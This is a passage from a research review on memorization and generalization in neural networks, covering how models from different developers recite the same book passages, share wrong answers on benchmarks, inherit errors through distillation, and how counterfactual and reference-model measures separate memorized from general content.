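Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared networks with the same architecture and different seeds, and got the opposite result from Usama and Chang. They rotated one network's activations to fit the other's, then measured the correlation. In image networks, training on ImageNet raised the correlation by an average of 145% in the first half of the layers and 494% in the second half. Kapoor and colleagues report the same trend for networks with different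 architectures, so the mix of architectures in Usama and Chang's study does not readily explain the disagreement. The disagreement could instead come from the studies' different measures or inputs.

Most of the similarity appeared during the first pass through the training pictures, long before accuracy stopped improving. In copies of the language model Pythia-160M with different seeds, similarity peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then levelled off or fell slightly. The models kept getting better at predicting text until the end of training, at 300 billion tokens.

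This timing is a problem for Huh and colleagues' argument that networks become alike because few solutions work well on many tasks. If that were the main cause, similarity should keep rising as the networks improve. Kapoor and colleagues instead attribute the similarity mostly to the architecture and the statistics of the inputs. That would fit the earlier finding that networks learn the same early filters from photographs with random labels.

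Memorization is also an unlikely source of the similarity in the image networks, because most of that similarity appeared when each network had seen every picture only once. But if the score barely changes over the remaining 290 billion tokens of Pythia's training, it can't show whether two models learn the same facts and skills or memorize the same texts during that period.

Kapoor and colleagues also tested image networks on 17 sets of unusual pictures, such as stylized ones. The early layers stayed similar, while the later layers grew less alike on the sets where the networks were less accurate. In Usama and Chang's tests, models also differed more where they failed on mathematics problems, but not on science problems, so the link between similarity and success varies with the task.

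### Comparisons between groups with the same architecture

Most of these objections do little to weaken the experiments on true and random labels. Morcos and colleagues compared networks with the same layers and widths on the same images, and did not search for the best-matching pair of layers. Any similarity that comes from the architecture alone would be present in both groups, so width and depth could not by themselves make the true-label networks look more alike than the random-label ones.

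Layers of equal width can still have different null baselines, because training can change a layer's effective dimension. Suppose a layer has an effective dimension of 10 in the true-label networks and 200 in the random-label networks. With 1,001 pictures, the average CKA under random pairing would be 0.01 for the first group and 0.20 for the second. Uncorrected scores would then understate how much more the true-label networks have in common, or exaggerate it if the dimensions were reversed. Morcos and colleagues used weighted CCA, but Gröger and colleagues found that chance inflates CCA scores too. Shuffling the pictures separately for each group would show whether the baselines differ. Attri and Guth's comparison of outputs avoids the problem.

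Width is more likely to have confounded the correlation of −0.96 between distance and test accuracy, because that correlation was measured across 13 network widths. The distance between untrained networks changed little with width, which suggests that width alone was not responsible. But training may have changed the effective dimension by different amounts at different widths, and comparing untrained networks would not detect that.

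## Language models that recite the same texts

Networks agreed on their training pictures because the researchers had given them all the same random labels. Companies that build language models assemble their training data separately, but their models have still memorized many of the same famous passages. Models from several companies can recite the same lines of the same novels, which general knowledge of English would not supply. This is the clearest counterexample to the inference that content shared between models is general knowledge.

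### Telling recitation from a good guess

The main evidence comes from Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They took 100 tokens from a book, gave a model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50 (about 37 words). If $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token at step $t$, the probability of the whole continuation is

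$$p=\prod_{t=1}^{50}p_t.$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would reproduce the continuation only about 0.5% of the time. At 50% per token, it would do so about once in a quadrillion attempts. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted, and therefore memorized, if the probability $p$ of reproducing the continuation was at least 0.1%. This requires a geometric mean of about 87% per token, and ordinary prose is far less predictable than that.

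They repeated the test every 10 characters through each book. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within at least one extracted continuation.

To check that predictable writing could not pass, they also ran the test on four books published in 2025, after Meta had collected the training data for its Llama 3.1 models. In one of them, a novel, every continuation except the copyright notice and popular quotations was at least a trillion times less likely than the threshold.

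Shorter matches are much weaker evidence of memorization. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 10-token continuations of Wikipedia text. It reproduced the text about 24% as often when the article was not in its training data as when it was. Two models can therefore agree on a short phrase that neither has memorized, because the wording is predictable.

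### The same passages in models from different companies

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have used for training. They picked 100 of the books at random and chose the rest deliberately, including bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. The results therefore do not represent books in general.

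For most of the books, most models could recite little beyond the copyright notice. Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was an intermediate case. The seven largest models, from Meta, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had all memorized the same passages in two parts of the novel. Both parts contain famous quotations with many copies online. An auditor who compared any two of these models on those passages would see them agree and wrongly classify the passages as generalized knowledge.

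The models memorized a few popular books much more extensively, but the amounts varied widely. The table shows the share of two novels that three models could recite, counting only continuations with a probability of at least 1%. All three had trained on Books3.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
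| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The two Llama shares for *Harry Potter* add up to 116.4%, so there must be at least 16.4% of the book that both models can recite. Comparing the two models would misclassify all of that shared text as general. Comparing Llama 3.1 with Pythia would misclassify at most 0.4% of the book, even though Pythia had trained on it too.

The inference that unshared content is memorized works better here. At the usual threshold of 0.1%, Llama 3.1 70B could recite about 49.1% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek V1 67B could recite 3.9%. The overlap is at most 3.9% of the book, so at least 45.2% is text that only Llama could recite. Treating unshared text as memorized would therefore correctly identify at least 92% of what Llama memorized from this book, though the text it missed could well be the best-known lines.

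A model may also have memorized more than the test reveals. Llama 3.1 70B could recite about 12.5% of *Beloved* with 50 tokens of context, but nearly 80% with 800 tokens. So when only one of two models recites a passage, both may have memorized it, with the other needing more context to recite it.

Commercial models provide similar but weaker evidence. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, report that models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek had stored much the same passages, and that the amounts memorized of each book had correlations of at least 0.90 between models. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, accepts that the longest passages are genuine but objects to the measure behind the correlation, because it counts matches as short as five words and the researchers did not test it on books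 that the models had never seen. A later version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* adds two checks that put chance matches well below its results, but neither uses unseen books. In its largest set of comparisons, about 77% of the words counted as memorized were in matches of fewer than ten words. The correlation could therefore partly reflect how predictable each book is.

### Why separate models store the same text

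Famous texts appear on many websites, so any large collection of web pages will contain them. Suppose two developers each collect a tenth of all web pages, with no page in common. If a quotation appears on 1,000 pages, each developer will have about 100 copies, and each model can memorize it separately. If a phone number appears on only one page, at most one of the models can have been trained on it.

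Models trained on separate pages may therefore still have seen the same texts. Kadkhodaie and colleagues removed near-copies from their set of photographs, but this is harder to do with text, because an otherwise unique web page can quote a famous speech.

Microsoft's Phi 4 provides direct evidence for this explanation. It was not trained on whole copyrighted books, but Cooper and colleagues still extracted text from four small parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, that Phi 4 had probably learned from other sources. The Llama models, which were trained on the book itself, also recited them. Whole books can also enter training data through other sources. *RECAP* (2025) found signs that OLMo 2 32B may have trained on copyrighted bestsellers, and attributes this to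 copies circulating online.

Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, looked for common patterns in 20 models from six families. They tested each model on samples of its own training data and counted a passage as memorized if the model, given 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. In most families, memorized passages had similar average token frequencies, and unmemorized passages tended to have lower ones. Larger models also memorized passages with less common tokens. There were many exceptions, with some passages of rare tokens memorized and some of common tokens not. Token frequency measures how common a passage's words are, not how many copies of the passage exist, so these results support the explanation only indirectly.

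The families also memorized similar kinds of text. In most of them, highly structured text such as computer code made up the largest share of the memorized material, while larger models memorized relatively more ordinary prose. This pattern is only approximate because the researchers sorted each family's data differently. For Pythia, they counted emails and European Parliament proceedings as structured text, and a set of mathematics problems as ordinary prose.

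Memorization rates differed between families by a factor of up to 100. They were highest in StarCoder, at nearly 10%, and lowest in the first generation of OLMo. StarCoder was trained only on code, so its rate partly reflects how repetitive code is. Each family was tested on different texts, so similar patterns across families do not mean that the models had memorized the same passages.

Counting actual copies gave a less clear result. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) compared the number of copies of book sentences in models' training data with how well the models predicted those sentences. Within a book, models predicted sentences with more copies slightly better, but the correlations between copies and prediction error for four models were between −0.016 and −0.056, and none was statistically significant. Differences between books were larger, but a comparison of model sizes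 suggested that these came from how well a model's predictions suited a book's style rather than from memorization.

Duplication could still be the cause of shared recitation, because the study measured small changes in how well models predicted sentences, whereas a model recites a passage in full only when it gives that passage a probability near 1. But given the study's results, an auditor should not treat one model's better predictions on a book as proof that it has seen more copies.

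### Repeated runs memorize similar amounts but different passages

Even models trained on the same data do not memorize exactly the same passages. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, found 151,598 passages of 50 tokens that a model with 1.6 billion weights could complete exactly when given the first half. They then deleted these passages from the training data and retrained the model from scratch five times. The five runs used the same architecture and data but differed in chance factors such as the order of the data.

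Each of the five new models still completed between 60,035 and 66,077 of the deleted passages, or about 41% on average. All five completed the same 34,185 passages, or 22.6%. If each model had completed a random 41%, all five would have had about 1,800 in common. Some passages are therefore much more likely than others to be completed by every model, but chance still affects which ones a particular model completes.

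Most of these completions were probably still memorized. The researchers had deleted only exact copies. They searched the remaining data for six passages that models still completed after this deletion or stricter ones, and found near-copies of all six. One was from the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which appears online with small differences in wording and punctuation.

Liu and colleagues also tried stricter deletions, removing any text that shared a run of 20 or 10 tokens with one of the passages. The surviving completions then shifted from quotations and standard phrases towards patterns such as numbered lists and the letters of the alphabet, which a model can continue without having seen the particular list.

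| Text deleted before retraining | Average completed by one model | Completed by all five | Shared by all five, as a percentage of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 62,271 | 34,185 | 55% |
| Any text sharing 20 tokens | 12,029 | 5,897 | 49% |
| Any text sharing 10 tokens | 4,073 | 2,666 | 65% |

If comparing models separated memorized from general content, the overlap would be low in the first row and high in the last. It is only slightly higher in the last. The models shared more than half of the completions in the first row, although many were probably memorized. They did not share about a third of those in the last row, although many followed general patterns.

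Liu and colleagues treated agreement between models as a sign of generalization. They reasoned that if their retrained model and GPT-2 XL, an older model trained on different data, completed a passage in the same way, the completion probably followed a general pattern. By this measure and two others, the share of general patterns rose as the deletions became stricter. Agreement can therefore help compare large groups of passages.

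Agreement between models is less reliable for a single passage, as one of the researchers' own examples shows. A well-known online paragraph, itself written in scrambled words, claims that people can read words with scrambled letters. GPT-2 XL and two of the researchers' models continued it identically, down to the misspellings, yet the researchers labelled it as something other than a simple pattern.

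Using more models would not solve this problem. The number of passages that every model completed fell from 49,606 with two models to 34,185 with five, and was still falling. But the remaining passages are the ones models are most likely to complete, and these can include quotations with many near-copies as well as general patterns.

### Whether models store a shared passage differently

Comparing models' internal representations might reveal memorization that can't be detected from their outputs. The image classifiers that had memorized the same random labels still differed in their later layers. If language models also store the same passage in different ways, an auditor could look for passages that two models recite identically but represent differently.

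The closest evidence comes from a study by Chen and colleagues of attention heads, the components in each Transformer layer that gather information from earlier tokens. The researchers disabled one head at a time, by replacing its output with the average of the other heads in its layer, and measured how much of a memorized passage changed. In the smallest first-generation OLMo model, disabling a head in the first layer changed about 15% of the tokens on average.

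Chen and colleagues then averaged the results within each layer to find which layers held the important heads. The distribution was similar within a family, with an average similarity close to 0.9 among Pythia models of different sizes. It differed more between families, except that the three generations of OLMo resembled one another. StarCoder differed most from the rest. The researchers conclude that each family's architecture, data and training method shape how it memorizes.

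However, the texts may explain some of these differences. In Pythia 12B, the most important heads for two passages from the same source overlapped by about 68% on average. For passages from different sources, the overlap was 15%, close to the 11% expected by chance. Which heads are important therefore depends strongly on the kind of text, and each family was tested on its own training data. This could help explain why StarCoder, which was trained only on code, differed from the other families.

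The results also do not show that the differences are specific to memorization, because the researchers disabled heads only while the models were reciting memorized passages. The same heads might be just as important when a model writes an original sentence. If so, their location would identify the model family but would not help an auditor find memorized text.

Another of their experiments did compare memorized passages with other passages. They added random noise to the activations in a model's first layer and measured how far the attention heads in later layers returned to their normal activity. The heads recovered less on memorized passages, which suggests that recitation depends on more fragile computations. This test could help an auditor examine a single model, but it does not show whether two models store the same passage differently.

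None of these studies compared how two models from different families represent a passage that both have memorized. Researchers could do this with Pythia and OLMo, whose training data is public, by finding passages that both models saw in training and can recite. They could measure the similarity of the models' activations on these passages, then on new passages that follow a general pattern and that both models therefore predict equally well. Each group of passages would need its own null baseline from shuffled passages.

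If the models' internal representations were less alike on the memorized passages, comparing them might identify memorization that both models share. But the difference might be small, because both models would be processing the same words and would represent much of their ordinary meaning in similar ways, whether or not they had memorized what came next.

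## Language models that give the same wrong answers

Language models from different companies choose the same wrong answers to test questions much more often than chance would predict. An auditor who excluded everything that matches a known text word for word therefore couldn't assume that the rest of what the models share is general knowledge.

### How often two wrong models match

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their test scores. Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, and Hugging Face had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. This excludes the agreement that accurate models must have because both are right on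 most questions.

Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Most Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the chance rate to 12.7%, but pairs there matched 42.3% of the time on average. Every Hugging Face pair and 97.5% of the Helm pairs matched more often than chance.

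More accurate models had more similar errors. Kim and colleagues estimated how much each characteristic of a pair contributed to its matching rate. On Helm, the expected rate for two models from different companies was 60% if both had average accuracy and about 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, where sharing an architecture added another 8.

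On the Helm leaderboard, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the roughly 3,100 questions that both got wrong, so they differed on about four. Even two closely related Llama models matched on only 97%. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the Google and Writer models. Similar training data alone is unlikely to produce such a close match. A common underlying model or a mix-up in the leaderboard's records would explain it more easily, but the answers aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

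### Correlated forecasts and estimates

Language models also seem to make similar errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, which counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and 0.78 without the questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

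This correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and each answers 50% plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If half the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each forecaster's noise has a variance of 0.01. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.25/0.26, or 0.96, although they share no beliefs about any event. A better sign of shared error is that all three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

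Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, corrected for a similar problem. They gave 15 models 529 Fermi problems, which require rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, and measured the errors in powers of ten. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, which alone would make their errors correlate. After the researchers removed this trend, the correlation between two models' errors still averaged 0.60 to 0.69, depending on the method. The models therefore tended to be wrong about the same questions in the same direction for some other reason.

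### Why majority votes gain so little

Majority voting among models works best when they make different mistakes. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper gives no chance rate for this figure, so it is not directly comparable with the 60% on Helm. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two failing models that had guessed at random would average 67%.

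The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The vote did better than 11 of the 15 models, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help. If 15 models with the same average accuracy, about 75%, had made independent errors, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. If all 15 had guessed at random, at least one would have been right on 98.7%, so the result does not support Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the models collectively "know" the answers.

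Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent information a group of models provides. If $k$ models' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the group is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent models. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. However many models joined, the value could not exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, and the best single model's was 71.8%.

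Some sentence pairs are harder than others, which would make even unrelated models fail on the same ones. Kohli allowed for this by sorting the pairs into three difficulty levels by how much people disagreed about them. Difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel and independent voters, though it might explain more if the pairs that are hard for models differ from those that are hard for people.

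All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them. An auditor could still reasonably trust a unanimous answer more than a divided one, but about one in eleven unanimous answers would be wrong.

Adding more models can make the majority more reliably wrong. According to a theorem in *Odds Law* (2026), the error rate of a majority vote with very many voters approaches the share of questions on which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose that on 10% of yes-or-no questions, 70% of models give the wrong answer. A vote among three models will get some of these questions right by luck, but a vote among a thousand will get almost all of them wrong.

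### Tempting options and faulty answer keys

Models may give the same wrong answer because of how a question is written. All 15 models missed two Colombian questions whose correct options were "both" and "none". Manrique and colleagues suggest that models prefer a specific, plausible option. If so, the shared errors reflect the format of the questions as well as any gap in legal knowledge.

Models can also prefer a particular answer letter. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that such preferences caused the largest shared pattern in the errors of 24 models, apart from overall skill. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letters, not the content. The pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a smaller excess remained without it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT and Claude models with a null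 baseline that kept each model's preferences among the options. For the two smaller of three Claude models, shared wrong answers were still more common than this baseline predicted, so these preferences do not fully explain them, though the test used only 46 questions.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) reports a larger comparison of 38 models on ten sets of test questions, adjusted for wrong options that many models choose. For each pair of models, Tieman and Markou used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match. If nearly every model tends to choose the same wrong option, this expected rate is high, and a match on that option counts for little.

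They then tested whether models that write differently make fewer of the same errors. Each model answered 100 open-ended prompts 50 times. If $C(x)$ is the size of a response after compression and $C(xy)$ the size of two responses compressed together, the distance between the responses is

$$\frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}.$$

Two responses that compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 bytes together have a distance of (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6. The more patterns they share, the less space they take together and the smaller the distance. Tieman and Markou also shuffled the bytes in each response, calculated the distances again, and used the results to remove the part of the original distance that came only from the mix of characters.

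Pairs of models that wrote more differently from each other shared fewer errors, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The relationship was weak. It had the same direction on all ten sets of questions, but the uncertainty range included zero on six of them. Even the fifth of pairs that wrote most differently shared more errors than expected. Tieman and Markou's measure combines how often two models fail on the same question with how often they choose the same wrong answer. They acknowledge that it therefore can't distinguish shared gaps in knowledge from a shared tendency to choose particular options.

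A faulty answer key can make two models appear to share an error when both are right, and can make accurate models look more alike than weak ones. Suppose the key is wrong for 20 of 1,000 four-option questions, and two models each give the true answer 90% of the time and otherwise choose a wrong option at random. On the 980 questions with a correct key, both models are wrong on an average of 9.8 and give the same wrong answer on 3.3 of those. On the other 20, both are marked wrong on an average of 18.7 and give the same answer on 16.2 of those, nearly always because both are right. Overall, their answers match on 68% of the questions where both are marked wrong. For two models that give the true answer only half the time, the figure is 34%. Faulty keys could therefore explain some of the link between accuracy and matching errors on the leaderboards.

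Fortuna and Bertalanič checked for this and flagged 5.5% of their answers as possible mistakes. Removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%, so faulty answers were not the main cause. In the Colombian test, 14 of 15 models missed a question with an option that read "thirty percent (10%)", an error that expert review had not caught. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles, the researchers reviewed every answer marked wrong that appeared at least six times, added the valid ones to the key and rescored all the models.

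### Shared data and shared ancestry

Models can also share errors because they learned from similar text or because one learned from another. In distillation, developers train a student model on a teacher model's outputs or train it to imitate the probabilities the teacher gives each token. Two models distilled from the same teacher are not independent sources of evidence, even if different companies built them.

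*ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether student models inherit errors from their teachers. The researchers deliberately trained teachers to end a list one item early, which they did in about 20% of their outputs. Students from four model families almost never made this mistake before training on text written by the teachers, but made it in roughly 19% to 23% of their outputs afterward.

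The effect depended heavily on the distillation method. Li and colleagues also had students write their own answers and learn from the teacher's probabilities for each token. One version raised the error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points within 42 training steps, while another raised it by less than 0.05 points. In the second version, each adjustment depended on how likely the student already was to make the mistake, so students were slow to learn a mistake they rarely made, though some did learn it with longer training. Shared ancestry can therefore cause shared errors, but it does not always.

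It is also hard to know which models share ancestry. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models to improve their own models. Students may inherit more than their teacher's errors, because a teacher that can recite its training data can expose them to that data too, as *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out. Using several teachers may not restore independence, because separate models often give very similar answers to open-ended questions, as *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports.

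Company names are a poor guide to whether models are independent. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference in error correlation between models from the same family and other pairs, whereas Kim and colleagues found that sharing a company had a small effect. In the Colombian test, models of similar ability gave similar answers, and Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. But that comparison provides little evidence about the effect of shared origins because it included correct answers, on which accurate models must agree.

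There is little direct evidence that shared data causes the errors. Spiro suggests that models inherited human biases from their training text. The evidence is that human forecasters' average errors before the release of ChatGPT had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' errors across five topics. Five topics are very few, and the human and model errors again included the same outcomes. Spiro also lists similar fine-tuning and architectures as possible causes, without separating them. To separate them, researchers would need to train models from scratch and vary the data, architecture and teacher one at a time.

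### Why a false rule would pass the test

Suppose several models learn from online discussions that heavier objects always fall faster, even in a vacuum. They would all apply this rule to a pair of objects that no training text mentions and give the same wrong answer. Unlike the image classifiers trained on random labels, these models would agree on new inputs, and their internal representations might match too.

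Such a rule is not memorized under Feldman's definition, since removing any one training example would hardly change the models' answers. It is not generalized knowledge either, because it gives wrong answers outside the training data. The proposed test would misclassify it as generalized knowledge because the models share it. The image generators that left the same unwanted patterns around new disks had a similar shared bias.

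Some shared errors look like the result of such rules. In Kohli's experiment, 51% of the errors on sentence pairs that all nine models got wrong were pairs mislabeled as contradictions, although only 16.5% of all pairs were contradictions. The models may apply that label more broadly than people do. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models whether each of 300 writing systems had each of ten features. On 172 of the 3,000 questions, all four gave the same wrong answer, which the paper attributes to a shared bias. However, the models could have picked up these errors one by one from their training data. Questions about invented writing systems would help show whether the models were applying a rule.

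An auditor needs correct answers from a source other than the models to find a false rule. Kim and colleagues tested using another model's answers instead. Each model used as a judge tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

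## Comparing a model with a twin that never saw the text

When two models give the same answer, they may have seen the same text, learned the same true rule or picked up the same false one. Researchers can test the first explanation by training a twin of one model in the same way but without the text in question. If the twin gives the same answer, the answer does not depend on that text. The twin would still share any false rule that other texts support, so this comparison can identify memorized answers but not wrong ones.

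### With the text and without it

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, extended Feldman's definition from labels to documents. For a document $x$ in a dataset $D$,

$$\text{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\subset D,\;x\in S}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S'\subset D,\;x\notin S'}\big[M(A(S'),x)\big].$$

As in Feldman's formula, $A$ is the training algorithm, and the score is performance with the example in the training data minus performance without it. Here $M$ measures how well a model predicts the document, and the averages are over random subsets of the dataset.

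In the following invented example, performance is the natural logarithm of the probability that a model continues a passage correctly.

| Passage | Trained with the passage | Trained without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private address | −5 | −120 | 115 |
| A counting sequence | −3 | −3.5 | 0.5 |

A model trained on both passages reproduces the address in about 0.7% of attempts and the counting sequence in about 5%. Both rates exceed the 0.1% threshold that Cooper and colleagues used for books, so both passages would count as memorized under a recitation test. A model trained without the passages still continues the counting sequence about 3% of the time but almost never produces the address, so only the address is memorized.

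Models from two companies might both recite an address because both trained on text containing it. A twin trained without that text rules out this explanation, so whatever it shares with the first model cannot depend on having seen the text.

### From single labels to whole documents

Training a separate set of twins for every example is impractical. Feldman and Zhang calculated that estimating the memorization of 50,000 pictures to within about 0.1 would take millions of training runs. They avoided this by reusing the 2,000 networks described earlier for every picture, since about 1,400 of the networks had trained on each picture and about 600 had not. The number of runs then depends on the precision required and doesn't grow with the number of pictures.

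Zhang and colleagues used the same method on three collections of about 2.1 million documents each. For each collection, they trained 400 language models with about 112 million weights, each on a random quarter of the documents, and measured the share of tokens each model predicted correctly. A news report entirely in capital letters had a memorization score of 0.65. Notices about stock options scored about 0.04, because many other notices followed the same template with a different company and price. Documents with unusual formats or mixed languages scored highest, followed by reports of specific events.

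A low score can also mean that a document was too hard to learn. Models did poorly on some badly formatted documents even after training on them, so the difference between those models and models that hadn't seen the documents was small. A low score is therefore evidence of general knowledge only if models that weren't trained on the document predict it well.

The score also depends on how long training lasts. The models' accuracy on new documents began to fall after about five passes through the data, but training ran for 60, so some of the gap may come from the twins getting worse at unseen text. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, contextual memorization, which compares a model with the best result that models without the text reach at any point in training. Under this measure, memorization of a text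 begins at the same point as under the counterfactual measure or later.

### How many bits a model stores

Morris and colleagues measure memorization with one reference model instead of a large set of twins. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the model under study gives a text and $q(x)$ the probability under the reference model, their estimate of unintended memorization in bits is

$$\text{mem}_U(x)=\log_2\max\{p(x),q(x)\}-\log_2 q(x).$$

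The estimate is zero when the reference model predicts the text at least as well as the model being tested. With the twin from the invented example as the reference, the model's unintended memorization is about 166 bits (115/ln 2) for the address and less than one bit for the counting sequence. Any other information the model has about the texts counts as generalization.

Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can store by training small language models on random sequences, which contain nothing to generalize. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence carried 704. The researchers knew the exact probabilities, so they did not need a trained reference model. As they added sequences, the total amount stored rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters (adjustable numbers) stored about 25 million bits,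 equivalent to about 35,700 complete sequences.

Across GPT-type models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of training raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the same approach with random labels and another family of small Transformers, but estimated only 0.78 bits per parameter.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on web text with all duplicates removed. Memorization rose until the data exceeded the model's capacity. Beyond that point, models memorized less about each text and became better at predicting new text. One explanation is that a full model has to save space by storing patterns that many texts share.

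With enough data, models could complete almost the same share of training passages as of unseen passages. The remaining recitation in this experiment was therefore due to generalization. That conclusion does not extend to famous novels, which may appear in training data through many copies and quotations.

### A version for representations

The methods so far compare predictions. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (Wang, Kaleem and colleagues, 2024) instead compares representations, the lists of numbers that networks called encoders produce from pictures for use in other tasks. In self-supervised learning, an encoder trains on pictures without labels and tends to learn similar representations for altered versions of one picture, such as two different crops.

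Let $f$ be an encoder trained with picture $x$ and $g$ one trained without it. If $x'$ and $x''$ are two altered versions of the picture and $d$ is the distance between their representations, the memorization score is

$$m(x)=\mathbb{E}_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_{x',x''}\big[d(g(x'),g(x''))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{f}\,\mathbb{E}_{x',x''}\big[d(f(x'),f(x''))\big].$$

In another invented example, if two crops of a picture are on average 0.7 apart in encoders that never saw it and 0.2 apart in encoders that did, the score is 0.5. Each distance is measured within one encoder, so the score doesn't require matching neurons between encoders, which is the problem CKA and CCA were designed to solve.

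In their CIFAR-10 tests, Wang and colleagues trained both encoders on 40,000 shared pictures and another 5,000 unique to each. The table shows the average scores, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Pictures | Average score |
|---|---|
| In the training data of $f$ only | 0.307 |
| In the training data of $g$ only | −0.312 |
| In both sets of training data | −0.001 |
| In neither | 0.100 |

The score of 0.100 is surprisingly high, since neither encoder had seen those pictures. Encoder $f$ may have handled new pictures slightly more consistently for some reason other than memorization. The large gap between the first two scores is still good evidence of memorization, because such an advantage would raise both scores equally.

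The encoders memorized unusual pictures most. Encoders trained with different self-supervised methods memorized similar pictures, but networks trained with labels memorized noticeably different ones. *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) uses the same score to find where in an encoder memorization occurs, and also reports that the most memorized pictures are outliers.

Here, too, memorization was useful, because the details the encoder had memorized from individual pictures helped it with a different task on different photographs. Wang and colleagues removed the 20,000 most memorized ImageNet pictures, retrained the encoder and adapted it to mark the objects in photographs. Its score fell from 45.4 to 43.8, compared with 44.4 after removing 20,000 random pictures.

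### Reducing the cost

Retraining is still the main obstacle to using reference models in routine audits, according to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026). Training only one pair of models takes less compute but gives unreliable results, because two training runs differ by chance even on identical data. Zhang and colleagues found that document rankings differed considerably between separate groups of six models but were very similar between groups of 96.

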